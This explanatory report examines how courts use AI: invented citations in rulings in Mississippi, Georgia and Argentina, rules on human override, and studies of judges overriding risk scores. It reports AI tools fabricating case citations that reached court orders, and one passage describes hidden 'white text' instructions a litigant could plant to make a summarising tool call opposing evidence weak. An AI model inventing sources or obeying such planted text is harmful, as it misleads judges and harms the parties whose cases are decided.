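Mississippi's lawyers asked for a correction on July 22, and the plaintiffs did not object, according to News From The States' *Attorneys baffled by federal judge's order that lists incorrect parties, wrong quotes*. Wingate replaced the order the next day. He called the mistakes "clerical" and refused to explain what had happened, according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*. He disclosed the use of AI only in October, after Grassley asked about it.

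Wingate then introduced two safeguards. A second law clerk independently reviews every draft before he sees it, and staff print all the cited cases from Westlaw and attach them to the final draft.

But the replacement order still cited a case that did not exist. In August 2025, Wingate made that order part of a preliminary injunction that blocked sections of the law while the lawsuit continued. The invented case was discovered only when the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, heard the state's appeal a year later. Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026) quotes the court's account of the discovery.

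By then, the citation had remained in the order through the state's request for a correction, the judge's own revision and a Senate inquiry. The new safeguard, printing the cited cases, would have exposed the error because the case doesn't exist, but apparently nobody applied it to the old order.

At the hearing, one judge asked whether the court could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision (Brewer, 2026, *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*). On October 22, 2026, the appeals court overturned the injunction and ordered the case reassigned to another judge (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban*).

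National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) quotes the court's reasons. Wingate had cut the false facts from his first order without explaining why it should stand without them. The court also thought he might be tempted to prove that his initial view had been right. Any judge who rewrites a faulty ruling faces that temptation, so it could have affected Neals's second opinion too, though there is no evidence that it did.

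The Fifth Circuit also held that Wingate had misapplied the law, so it would probably have overturned the injunction even without the AI errors. We can't tell whether Wingate would have granted the injunction without them. The injunction kept Mississippi from enforcing the blocked sections for more than a year.

### Orders drafted by a party's lawyer

An error in a filing can end up in a ruling if the judge adopts a lawyer's text. Judges in many American state courts commonly rely on lawyers to draft proposed orders (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). This saves the judge time, but the lawyer who drafts the order represents one side.

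Cases invented by AI seem to have reached a court order in a Georgia divorce. Nimat Shahid asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before he gave notice of the divorce by publication. The court refused, in an order that relied on two cases that do not exist. Her husband's lawyer had cited both in an earlier filing and appears to have drafted the order.

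Shahid pointed out the fake cases on appeal. Her husband's lawyer ignored the point and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were either fictitious or irrelevant. The lawyer cited one of the fictitious cases to support a request for legal fees. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), the appeal court cancelled the order, required a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most the rules allow. The court did not decide who had put the fake cases into the order, and it only suspected the use of AI.

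The discovery also helped Shahid because she had not supplied a transcript of the hearing. Without one, an appeal court normally presumes that the trial court followed the law, but the two fake cases rebutted that presumption. The appeal court did not decide whether she was right about the notice, so we don't know whether a properly researched order would have favoured her.

A more serious Georgia case involved Hannah Payne, convicted of murder by a jury. The trial court denied her a new trial in a 33-page order that followed a 37-page draft from the prosecution. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Court Order Apparently Included AI-Hallucinated Cases, Copied from Prosecutor's Proposed Order* (2026) reports that, at the appeal hearing, the state's chief justice counted at least five citations to cases that do not exist and five more to cases that did not support the point they were cited for.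 The prosecutor replied that the court had revised her draft, but the chief justice told her that the fake cases were also in her original brief.

In May 2026, the Georgia Supreme Court cancelled the order and sent the case back to the trial court, according to Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026). The conviction stands, but the trial court has to decide again whether Payne should get a new trial.

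An appeal does not always help, because a party generally must object at the right time, which is difficult if nobody has checked the citations by then. *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman, 2026) describes a third Georgia order that a party's lawyer had drafted, and mentions a litigant who forfeited the right to complain that a court had relied on fictitious cases.

### A chatbot's reply in an Argentine conviction

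In June 2025, a judge in the Argentine province of Chubut sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for robbery. The judgment contained a line in Spanish, just before section IV, that means "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste". Section IV rejected the defence's objections to two central pieces of evidence: security camera footage and an expert's comparison of the man with the person in the footage.

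The defence appealed without mentioning the line of chatbot text in the ruling, but the appeal judges noticed it themselves. In Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel's *PROVINCIA DEL CHUBUT c/ P.R.A* (2025), they annulled the conviction and ordered a new trial. They could not tell what the trial judge had asked the chatbot to do, and thought he had probably delegated the decision to it. They also found section IV illogical, because it suggested that he had weighed the evidence before deciding whether it was valid.

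In March 2026, the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed the annulment of the conviction in *PROV. DEL CHUBUT c/ PAYALEF, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja* and told a new panel to hear the man's original appeal. It reasoned that an appeal court reviews the reasons a judge gives, not the tools the judge used to reach them. Breaking the province's rules on AI invalidates a judgment only if the breach caused specific harm or substantially affected a constitutional right.

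This standard prevents a convicted person from escaping punishment because of a harmless slip, and the defence can still argue that section IV is wrong. But it is hard to prove that a chatbot replaced the judge's own reasoning if only the judge knows the prompt. Neither court identified an invented source in the judgment, so we don't know whether AI made any error that affected the result.

Another Argentine appeal court did annul a ruling because it could not find the sources cited. A family court in Olavarría had refused to set a fee for an official curator in a case about a person's legal capacity. The appeal court in Azul searched for the scholarship and precedents cited in the decision and asked the family court for them, without success. According to Marval's *Ruling Annulled due to Unverified Citations Using AI*, the appeal court inferred that someone had misused AI and sent the case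 back for a new decision.

The two results are compatible. In Azul, the missing sources were essential to the reasoning, so the decision lacked a proper legal basis whether or not AI had produced them. In Chubut, the highest court saw proof that the judge had used AI, but no proof that this had harmed the defence.

### How the errors came to light

| Ruling | Who noticed or raised the error | Result so far |
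|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, shareholder lawsuit | The losing side's lawyer | Same decision in a new opinion |
| Mississippi, first order | The losing side's lawyers | Same decision in a replacement order |
| Mississippi, replacement order and injunction | Found at the appeal hearing | Injunction overturned, also for errors of law |
| Georgia, divorce | The losing party | New hearing |
| Georgia, murder | The chief justice | Trial court must decide again |
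| Chubut, robbery | The appeal judges | Annulment reversed, new appeal hearing |
| Olavarría, curator's fee | The appeal judges | Lower court must decide again |

In most of these cases, somebody put unverified text into a draft, and the judge issued the draft before a second person had checked it against the sources. Neals and Wingate already had review procedures, but issued these drafts without following them. In the Georgia cases, the judge should have been the second reader. The federal judiciary released its interim guidance on AI on July 31, 2025, after both federal rulings.

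Judges, as well as junior staff and lawyers, can introduce such errors. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that an Oklahoma state judge admitted using ChatGPT for research and drafting an order that cited two non-existent cases.

The losing side has the strongest reason to check a ruling. Even when appeal judges found the errors, they did so only because the losing side had appealed. The winner has little reason to look for mistakes, although the winning plaintiffs in Mississippi did not oppose the correction.

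### Errors that nobody noticed

The number of known cases does not show how common faulty rulings are, because nobody knows what share of them is discovered. If courts worldwide had found ten, the total might be 20 at a detection rate of 50%, or 1,000 at a rate of 1%. The rate probably differs between courts and types of case.

Invented cases are probably also overrepresented, because they are easier to catch than real cases cited for the wrong point. Accurate text from a chatbot may leave no trace. The appeal judges in Chubut wrote that they would never have discovered that AI was used without the leftover sentence.

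Withdrawn rulings are also harder to study. Judges Neals and Wingate removed their faulty rulings from public view so that nobody would cite them. A researcher who collected only the current versions would therefore miss the errors. Copies of both faulty rulings survive because lawyers attached them to other filings.

Researchers could estimate the number of faulty rulings by checking every citation in a random sample. They would also need a sample from before chatbots became common, because judges and lawyers made citation mistakes then too. Such a study would still miss misuse of AI that left the citations correct, and none seems to have been published.

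Errors are probably most likely to escape notice when the losing party has no lawyer. That party may not know how to look up a citation and may assume that a judge's order is accurate. Free databases do not contain every case, so failing to find a case in one does not prove that it is fake. A lawyer with Westlaw can find out in minutes whether the case exists.

After the Georgia divorce ruling, the legal news site Above the Law argued that opposing lawyers and careful judges had usually caught fake cases in time. But it said that eventually, someone without a lawyer would inevitably miss one and a busy judge would sign the other side's draft. Even someone who becomes suspicious has to pay for an appeal and file it on time. A tenant who loses an eviction case because of an invented precedent may have to move out before anyone checks the precedent.

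## How is human override supposed to work?

Almost every rule on AI in courts requires a judge to make the final decision. Few guarantee what the judge needs in order to disagree with the tool, such as time to check its work, and several let judges use AI without telling the parties. Parliaments have mostly voluntary guidelines.

### What a judge needs to overrule a tool

Suppose a customer sues a builder over a leaking roof, and the judge reads an AI summary of the 300-page file. According to the summary, the customer never complained before making the final payment. But an email on page 212 contains a complaint. To catch the mistake and act on it, the judge needs:

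- authority to reject the summary,
- access to the file behind it,
- time to read that file,
- enough knowledge of the law and the tool to suspect a mistake, and
- no penalty for disagreeing.

Many tools link each statement in a summary to its source, but a link can't confirm that something never happened, because no single page can prove it. The judge has to read the whole 300-page file, which takes five hours at a page a minute. If the court now allows an hour per case because judges have summaries, the judge still has the authority to reject the summary but has time to check only a fifth of the file.

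In a lecture that Rozenberg describes in *Intelligence v Independence*, the senior English judge Victoria Sharp warned that managers' aims may come before judges' constitutional role if courts choose and evaluate AI tools mainly for their efficiency. A judge who falls behind on a target for closed cases may be penalized for checking carefully, even if nobody objects to any particular decision. The penalty can also be more direct, as when Chinese software alerts a supervisor that a judge has departed from its recommendation.

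The knowledge to check AI output is hardest to guarantee, because judges most want help with subjects they know least about. Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment in 2023. He explained that he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one, according to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026). A judge who is new to patent law could not make the same check. Experienced judges may also get worse at checking. In an October 2026 speech, Singapore's chief justice, Sundaresh Menon, listed "skills fade" among the risks of working with AI, according to the Supreme Court of Singapore's *Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon Highlights the Importance of Human Judgment* (2026).

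### Five designs

**The judge can decide before consulting the tool**, so that it can't influence the decision. In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a ruling by a judge in Cartagena that included ChatGPT's answers to legal questions. The judge had upheld an order in favour of an autistic child whose health insurer was charging fees. The Court found that he had not handed the decision to the chatbot, because he had made and justified it before asking the questions.

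Usually, only the judge knows whether they formed their view before or after seeing the software's answer. A court could make the order clear by having judges record a provisional view before the software shows its answer. This design saves less time than the others, since the judge still has to read the file. A judge who has already decided may also use the tool only to find supporting arguments.

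**The tool gives sources but no conclusion.** Wu's *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* reports that Samantha Jessner, one of the Los Angeles judges testing Learned Hand, asks it for the controlling authorities on a question of California law. She can then read the cases herself.

Three US federal appeals courts similarly limit the role of the AI they use to check whether filings meet formal requirements. Judge Jeffrey Sutton explained that the software flags faults but does not reject appeals, and that the clerk's office then asks the litigant to file again, according to a Reuters story reported by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). A litigant whose filing is wrongly flagged therefore loses some time but not the appeal.

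**A second reader checks the work.** If two readers each independently miss 20% of errors, only 4% of errors will get past both. But if both work from the same faulty summary, the second reader may miss almost all the same errors as the first. In the roof case, the second reader would need the 300 pages too.

Brazil's Resolution 615, issued by the National Council of Justice in 2025, requires the court's internal system to record automatically when a judge uses generative AI to help write a decision. A log that included prompts would have helped the appeal judges in Chubut, Argentina, who could not tell what the trial judge had asked the chatbot to do.

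But a log can also discourage judges from disagreeing with a tool. If supervisors use the log to count how often each judge rejects the recommendations, accepting them becomes the safer choice. This risk is greater when the log goes to the person who decides on promotions than when it goes to an auditor looking for errors.

**The parties know and can object.** In the roof case, the customer would spot the missing email at once if the judge sent both sides the summary. A general notice that the court uses AI is much less useful because it gives the customer nothing specific to correct.

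Sarah Smith, a state judge in Illinois, gave a general notice of this kind in August. The notice describes AI as a "productivity tool" for tasks such as editing and summarising. Smith already required lawyers to disclose some of their AI use, and she told the National Law Review in *Illinois Judge's Standing Order on AI Use Marks a Shift* that it would be unfair not to expect the same of herself.

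The main argument against disclosure is that judges have never had to reveal their preparatory work, including memos from their clerks. Disclosure might also lead losing parties to challenge sound rulings merely because a judge used AI. California's tentative rulings avoid part of this problem, because the parties can contest an error before the hearing without knowing whether a person or a machine made it. However, a tentative ruling may leave out a fact that would have changed the result.

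### Rules for courts

The main rules differ in how far they require any of these designs.

| Rules | Forbid or warn against | Require or recommend | Leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts, interim guidance (2025) | Warn against delegating core judicial functions | Recommend independent verification | Whether to disclose AI use |
| California, court rule and standard (2025) | Let each court ban AI | Require a policy from any court that allows it | Much of how judges use AI in deciding cases |
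| England and Wales, guidance (2025) and position statement (2026) | Forbid AI from determining outcomes | Require judges to read the underlying documents and verify AI output | Whether to tell the parties |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties (from December 2027) | Forbid the sale of high-risk tools that do not meet the requirements | Require tools that users can overrule, and competent people to oversee them | Which preparatory tools are exempt |
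| Spain, instruction to judges (2026) | Forbid replacing the judge | Require human control and officially provided tools | How much checking is enough |
| Brazil, Resolution 615 (2025) | Forbid some predictions about people | Require review by the judge and an internal log | Whether to mention AI in the ruling |
| China, Supreme People's Court opinion (2022) | Forbids AI from replacing judges | Requires courts to let users decline AI help | How supervisors use the results |
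| Colombia, judgment T-323 (2024) | Forbids replacing human reasoning | Requires openness and verification | Detailed rules, left to the judiciary's governing council |

### American rules

The US federal judiciary's interim guidance of July 31, 2025 is a set of suggestions. The judiciary has not published it, but the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described it in a letter to Senator Grassley. It cautions against delegating core judicial functions to AI, including "decision-making or case adjudication", and advises extreme caution with novel legal questions. It also suggests that users independently verify everything the AI produces and consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom.

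These suggestions don't settle whether a judge may decide a case and then have AI write the reasons. A judge who does this has arguably not delegated the decision. But the losing party would attack those reasons on appeal, and other courts may rely on them. The guidance also encourages courts to define which tasks people may use approved tools for, so the answer may vary between courthouses.

Nothing seems to have replaced the guidance. In September 2026, Judge Sidney Thomas, who chairs the judiciary's 24-member AI task force, said the group had identified more than 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations. InternetUA reported that the task force expected to present more within a year.

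California has binding rules on generative AI in its courts, but the strictest of them do not cover the work of deciding cases. The state's Judicial Council adopted Rule 10.430 in July 2025 (Judicial Council of California, *Amendment to the California Rules of Court*, 2025). Courts had until December 15, 2025 to adopt a policy on generative AI or ban its use (Open Legal Blog Archive, *Law360 has California Courts Set AI Rules Allowing Flexibility For Judges*, 2025).

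The Judicial Council of California's *AI Task Force Workstreams* (2025) explains that the model policy covers all use by court staff, but covers judges only in tasks outside their adjudicative role. For rulings, judges have a separate standard, 10.80, which is a recommendation. A California judge may therefore face firmer rules when using AI to write a staff memo than when using it to write a judgment.

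The disclosure rule is also narrow. A court's policy must require a label only if a work for the public consists entirely of AI output, so a staff member who rewrites one sentence of an AI-written notice does not have to mention AI.

California's Senate Bill 574, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026). It bans lawyers from delegating the practice of law to generative AI and requires them to check every citation personally and to disclose AI use in court documents. Arbitrators may not delegate "any part of their decision-making process". To rely on AI-generated information from outside the record, they must tell the parties and, where practical, let them comment.

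The law does much less about judges. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 574* (2026), cited careless reliance on AI by both lawyers and judges as a concern. The R Street Institute, a think tank, said the bill that the state senate passed in January bars judges from delegating decisions. But according to Mondaq's *California SB 574 Would Bar Attorneys From Delegating The Practice Of Law*, the final text only directs the Judicial Council to revisit Standard 10.80, with no deadline.

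From January, a private arbitrator in California will therefore have a stricter statutory duty than a judge. The ban may also affect services like the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, which drafts an award before a human arbitrator rules. A losing party could argue that a human who only edits such a draft has delegated part of the decision. A Quebec court has already annulled an award because the arbitrator delegated decision-making to AI.

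Other states have set different limits. New York's interim policy of October 2025 applies to judges as well as staff. It also covers court work on personal devices, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff* (2025).

The National Center for State Courts, which advises state courts, sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. According to the R Street Institute's summary, pretrial risk assessments are high risk, so a human must review the output and make the final decision. Drafting opinions is a moderate risk, for which the center recommends actively checking accuracy. This ranking is questionable, because an opinion that refuses to release someone before trial affects that person's rights at least as much as the risk score it discusses.

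### England and Wales

The judges' guidance of October 2025 is still current, and EIN's *Judiciary issues new guidance on the use of artificial intelligence* reproduces it in full. Judges are personally responsible for material in their name and "must always read the underlying documents". The guidance lists summarising as a potentially useful task but does not recommend AI for legal research or analysis. According to the guidance, AI can remind judges of material they would recognise as correct but is a poor way to find new information they cannot verify.

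Judges who follow the guidelines do not generally have to tell the parties that they used AI, so a party who suspects a mistake would have to find it in the judgment itself.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated October 9, 2026, supplements the guidance and describes the approach as "cautious but positive". The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, according to Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*. The judiciary has also piloted various tools on tasks that include building chronologies and analysing documents, to find out how much checking the tools need.

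The statement allows only approved tools, which must keep their data in the UK and have web access switched off. This protects confidential files, but without web access a tool's answers may miss a recent judgment unless the court supplies it, so judges have to check the current law elsewhere. Legal Cheek adds that a central steering group will have sole oversight of how the judiciary develops, pilots and deploys the tools, and people can take concerns to it.

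The two documents are not fully consistent about which tools judges may use. The older guidance tells judges to disable chat history in public chatbots that allow it, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which suggests that judges may use these chatbots with care. The new statement restricts judges to approved tools. Judges would benefit from a single list of the tools they may use and for which tasks.

### The EU AI Act

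The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on both the companies that build AI tools and the courts that use them. Its list of high-risk systems includes tools that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. The list also includes similar tools for alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration.

Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

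For the judge in the roof case, these articles cover authority and competence well. Neither mentions time, although a court could treat it as part of the "necessary support". Neither protects a person who disagrees with the system from a bad performance review. Article 14 requires two people to confirm the system's result only when software identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as a face, so it does not require a second reader for a judge's tool.

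The Act has stronger disclosure rules than the American and English ones. A court that uses a high-risk tool to help make decisions about people must tell those people. But an amendment postponed this duty and the oversight rules by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

Tools that do not materially influence decisions are also exempt, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The company that provides the tool is the first to assess whether it qualifies, and must document that assessment. Software that puts a file's pages in order seems clearly exempt. A summary is harder to classify because an error in it could influence the decision, even if the company calls it preparation. The summary in the roof dispute, for example, contains a false finding on what may be the decisive fact.

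### Spain, Brazil and China

In an instruction issued in January 2026, Spain's judicial council barred judges from letting AI replace them in assessing evidence or applying the law. For work on cases, judges must use systems that the council or the justice authorities provide. Under a 2023 Spanish decree, drafting software may produce a draft only when the user asks for one, so a judge can read the file before seeing any machine-written answer. The user must also be able to change all of the draft.

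Brazil's Resolution 615 sorts tools by risk. As Ferrari and colleagues explain, it bans some uses, such as predicting from someone's personality traits whether they will reoffend. It treats help with drafting as low-risk if the judge gives the instructions and controls the final version. Software that reaches conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts is high-risk.

With a language model, this distinction depends heavily on the prompt. A judge who types "Write up my decision that the builder must pay" is requesting drafting help, while one who types "Draft a ruling in this case" is asking the model to choose a winner. Both prompts produce a document that looks like a judgment, so a court would need to see the prompts to tell which category applied. The judge may decide whether to mention the AI in the ruling, and the parties may never learn about it.

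The Chinese opinion, issued by the Supreme People's Court in December 2022, bars AI from replacing judges however far the technology advances, and gives users the right to decline its help or stop using it at any time. But the opinion also allows courts to use AI results as a reference in supervising judges, which makes that right harder to use.

### Rules for parliaments

The EU AI Act's high-risk list does not cover software for drafting or checking laws. One heading mentions "democratic processes", but the entry under it covers only systems intended to influence elections, referendums or how people vote in them, not how members vote in parliament. The list includes systems that decide who qualifies for a public benefit but not those that help a ministry write the eligibility rules, though a mistake in those rules could affect many more people.

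The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, published its voluntary *Guidelines for AI in Parliaments* in December 2024. The guidelines treat AI as support for members and staff, call for human oversight, and advise parliaments to start with small, low-risk projects.

Legislatures already have some of the checks that courts lack. A bill usually goes through several readings, and the opposition can see the text and attack it in public. These checks work best on the bill's wording, which everyone can read, and less well when AI has shaped the material around the bill. For example, if software mistakenly groups two different amendments together, members may vote on them without noticing the difference. Parliament could show each proposed grouping to the members who wrote the amendments and let any of them demand a separate vote. Members would need no technical knowledge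 to do this, because they know what their own amendments do.

Human override also takes time. If staff receive the final version of a bill an hour before the vote, they can investigate only a few of a checker's warnings, so the right to amend the text is of little use until after the bill becomes law.

### Does "advisory-only" mean anything?

Advisory-only means that a tool may inform a decision but a human must make it. The label doesn't indicate how much the tool influenced the ruling that the human signs.

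The AI summary in the roof case can affect who wins without recommending a winner. If it leads the judge to believe that the customer never complained, the builder may win. Even transcription can affect a case this way. The Ninth Circuit, where people without lawyers filed 49% of appeals last year, uses AI to turn handwritten filings into readable text. If the software drops the word "not" from a sentence, a judge who reads only the typed version will consider a different argument from the one the litigant made.

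A ranking can influence a decision even if every item in it is accurate. Suppose ten equally relevant precedents exist, five for each side, and a busy judge reads only the first three. In a random order, all three would favour the same side about 17% of the time. If a tool always puts three precedents for the same side first, every judge who asks the same question will get a one-sided selection, without seeing any recommendation they could reject.

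Parties may also try to steer the tool. The English guidance warns of "white text", meaning instructions in a document that software can read but people cannot see. A litigant could hide a line telling the tool to describe the other side's evidence as weak. The judge would then receive that party's argument in what looks like a neutral summary.

Menon suggests a more useful scale than a division between advice and decision. He finds the case for AI strongest when it acquires information, weaker when it analyses material or proposes outcomes, and weakest when it writes a judge's reasons. A summary is hard to place on this scale because it both gathers and selects information. Menon also warns that a poor tool or workflow can make a sound use unsafe. One risk he names is "hidden institutional delegation". This could happen if a court made summaries the default and cut reading time, even though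 no judge chose to let software decide which facts matter.

Human assistants can steer judges too, as when a law clerk leaves an email out of a memo that the parties rarely see. This is a fair objection to banning AI summaries while keeping clerks. But a clerk works for one judge or a few, while a single AI product may summarise files for hundreds, so the same flaw can affect many more cases.

The English requirement that judges read the underlying documents is the most direct protection, because the judge does not depend on what the tool selects. It also removes much of the reason for buying the tool. A judge who reads all 300 pages of the roof file will probably find the email, but the tool will save little more than the time needed to write a chronology.

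## Do officials overrule the tool when it is wrong?

Judges often overrule AI tools, but many of their overrides make the result worse. Most of the evidence is about risk scores, which predict whether a defendant will miss court or commit another crime if released. There is very little evidence on whether judges notice a misread precedent in an AI draft or a fact missing from an AI summary.

### Errors that review removes and adds

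Suppose a tool gives the wrong answer in 10 of 100 cases, and a reviewer catches 6 of those errors but also wrongly rejects 5 of the 90 correct answers. The 4 missed errors and 5 new ones leave 9 wrong decisions, so reviewing all 100 cases reduces the number of errors by one.

In general, the share of decisions that are wrong after review is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*r*

where *e* is the tool's error rate, *c* is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and *r* is the share of correct answers the reviewer wrongly rejects. Review helps only if *ec* is larger than (1 − *e*)*r*.

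When a tool becomes more accurate, the same reviewer can therefore start to do more harm than good. If the tool errs in only 2 of 100 cases and the reviewer's habits stay the same, about six decisions will be wrong after review, compared with two before it. A court that counts only the errors its judges catch would not notice, because a judge who wrongly rejects a correct result appears to be exercising independent judgment.

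### How often judges depart from a score

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports the first randomised trial of a risk score in a working court, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses a defendant's age and criminal record to predict missed court dates and new crimes. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. Court staff calculated the scores for every case but showed them to the judge only if the case number was even.

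The preliminary data covered 1,891 cases. The judge released defendants without requiring money in 705 cases with the tool and 705 without it, about three-quarters of each group.

The tool did change some individual decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) found that the judge's decisions differed from the tool's recommendations in about 30% of cases when the judge did not see them and about 25% when the judge did. Most of the agreement was therefore not deference, since decisions matched the recommendations in about 70% of cases even when the judge had not seen them.

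*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial of the same tool, with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Judges there made the first bail decision from paper files, without a hearing. The table compares both trials with *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city. The Dane County rates use case counts from Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024), a preprint of the later paper.

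| | Judge was stricter when the tool recommended release | Judge was more lenient when the tool recommended something stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County, recommendation hidden | 15% | 57% |
| Dane County, recommendation shown | 11% | 48% |
| Utah, recommendation hidden | 80% | 15% |
| Utah, recommendation shown | 72% | 16% |
| Mid-Atlantic city, recommendation shown | 12% | 54% |

The Wisconsin judge was usually more lenient than the tool, and the Utah judges were much stricter. Seeing the recommendation changed their decisions only a little. The Utah judges' decisions differed from the tool's recommendation in 72% of cases when they saw it and in 80% when it was hidden, so the 72% override rate does not by itself show that they examined each recommendation critically.

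*Man and machine*, a 2026 review of research on AI and judges, concludes that risk scores have at most a very modest effect on judges and finds no sign that judges rely on the scores too much. That fairly describes the Wisconsin trial, but judges in Kentucky responded more strongly to the scores.

### Recommendations and blame

Kentucky has used risk scores before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation that judges not require money bail from defendants with a low or moderate score. The method for calculating the scores stayed the same.

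Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used about 131,000 cases to compare low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones, for whom the law added no recommendation. After the law took effect, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants whom judges released without requiring money rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, so part of this rise may have come from judges who had previously ignored the scores. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased such releases by 30–40% in cases near the line between moderate and high risk.

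The recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendant. Albright's explanation is that it reduced their share of the blame. If someone commits a crime after release, a judge who followed the recommendation can blame the legislature. Judges could override the recommendation by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to a court officer on the phone. They seem to have kept requiring money bail in about half of the cases.

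Judges who overrode the tool by requiring money may have accepted its prediction but disagreed about how much risk justifies bail. The legislature set the cutoff at 14 points on a 24-point scale, although a cutoff of about 4 would have matched what judges were already doing.

Fear of blame may also explain why sentences fell overall in Virginia after the state introduced a risk score for sex offenders in 2001, even though the score could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), who report this fall in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, suggest that a low score may have protected lenient judges from political attack. Many judges told them that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have reoffended.

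Elections can also make judges more likely to follow a tool. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that, just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then soon returned to their usual practice. Misconduct by released defendants hardly changed, so there is little sign that following the tool more often made anyone safer.

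### Were the overrides right?

Overrides are hard to judge because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues addressed this by using the more or less random assignment of defendants to 62 judges in the mid-Atlantic city. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so their cases indicate how risky that whole group was.

The researchers then compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, for example, they compared that decision with releasing the 80 who had the lowest scores. If more of the judge's 80 than the tool's 80 missed court or were arrested again, the judge's overrides made the decisions less accurate.

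That was the result for 90% of the judges. On average, their overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than random overrides would have.

The other 10% of judges beat the tool. Their experience and politics were similar to their colleagues', but far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

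Letting only the best judges override the tool would require knowing who they are, and Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates are generally too imprecise to identify individual judges reliably.

The Wisconsin results suggest the opposite. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge made about as many errors with the tool as without it, and that the tool alone would have done worse, requiring cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results.

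The two findings can be reconciled because they measure different things. Angelova and colleagues tested how well each judge ranked defendants by risk, holding the number of releases fixed. In the Wisconsin comparison, the tool also scored worse if it recommended cash bail too often. A tool can rank defendants well but set the cutoff for cash bail at the wrong level of risk. The Wisconsin results also come from one judge, as *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes, and that judge may have been unusually good.

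Sometimes an override is a mistake only when judged by the tool's own standard. In 2002, Virginia began recommending alternatives to jail or prison for nonviolent offenders with the lowest risk scores, a group meant to include about a quarter of those eligible. Stevenson and Doleac studied statewide sentencing records from around that time and found that offenders who just qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it. But judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations.

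The score changed who went to jail without changing how many did, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that young people got higher scores because they reoffend more often, but judges have long treated youth as grounds for leniency. Young offenders' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders, and would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

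A judge who spares a 19-year-old with a high risk score may expect another offence and still think prison is undeserved. Counting that decision as an error assumes that the only purpose of sentencing is to prevent crime. In the published version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe strict compliance with the tool as a trade-off in which fewer people would be in jail or prison overall, but young defendants would get longer sentences.

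### Different treatment at the same score

Besides showing automation bias, judges can overrule the tool more often for some groups than for others. Urging judges to overrule it more often would reduce automation bias but could make the unequal treatment worse.

Suppose a tool gives the same high score to 50 white and 50 black defendants and recommends jail for all of them. The judge overrides the recommendation for 20 of the white defendants and 10 of the black ones. The judge has then jailed 60% of the white defendants and 80% of the black ones, even though an overall override rate of 30% looks like careful review.

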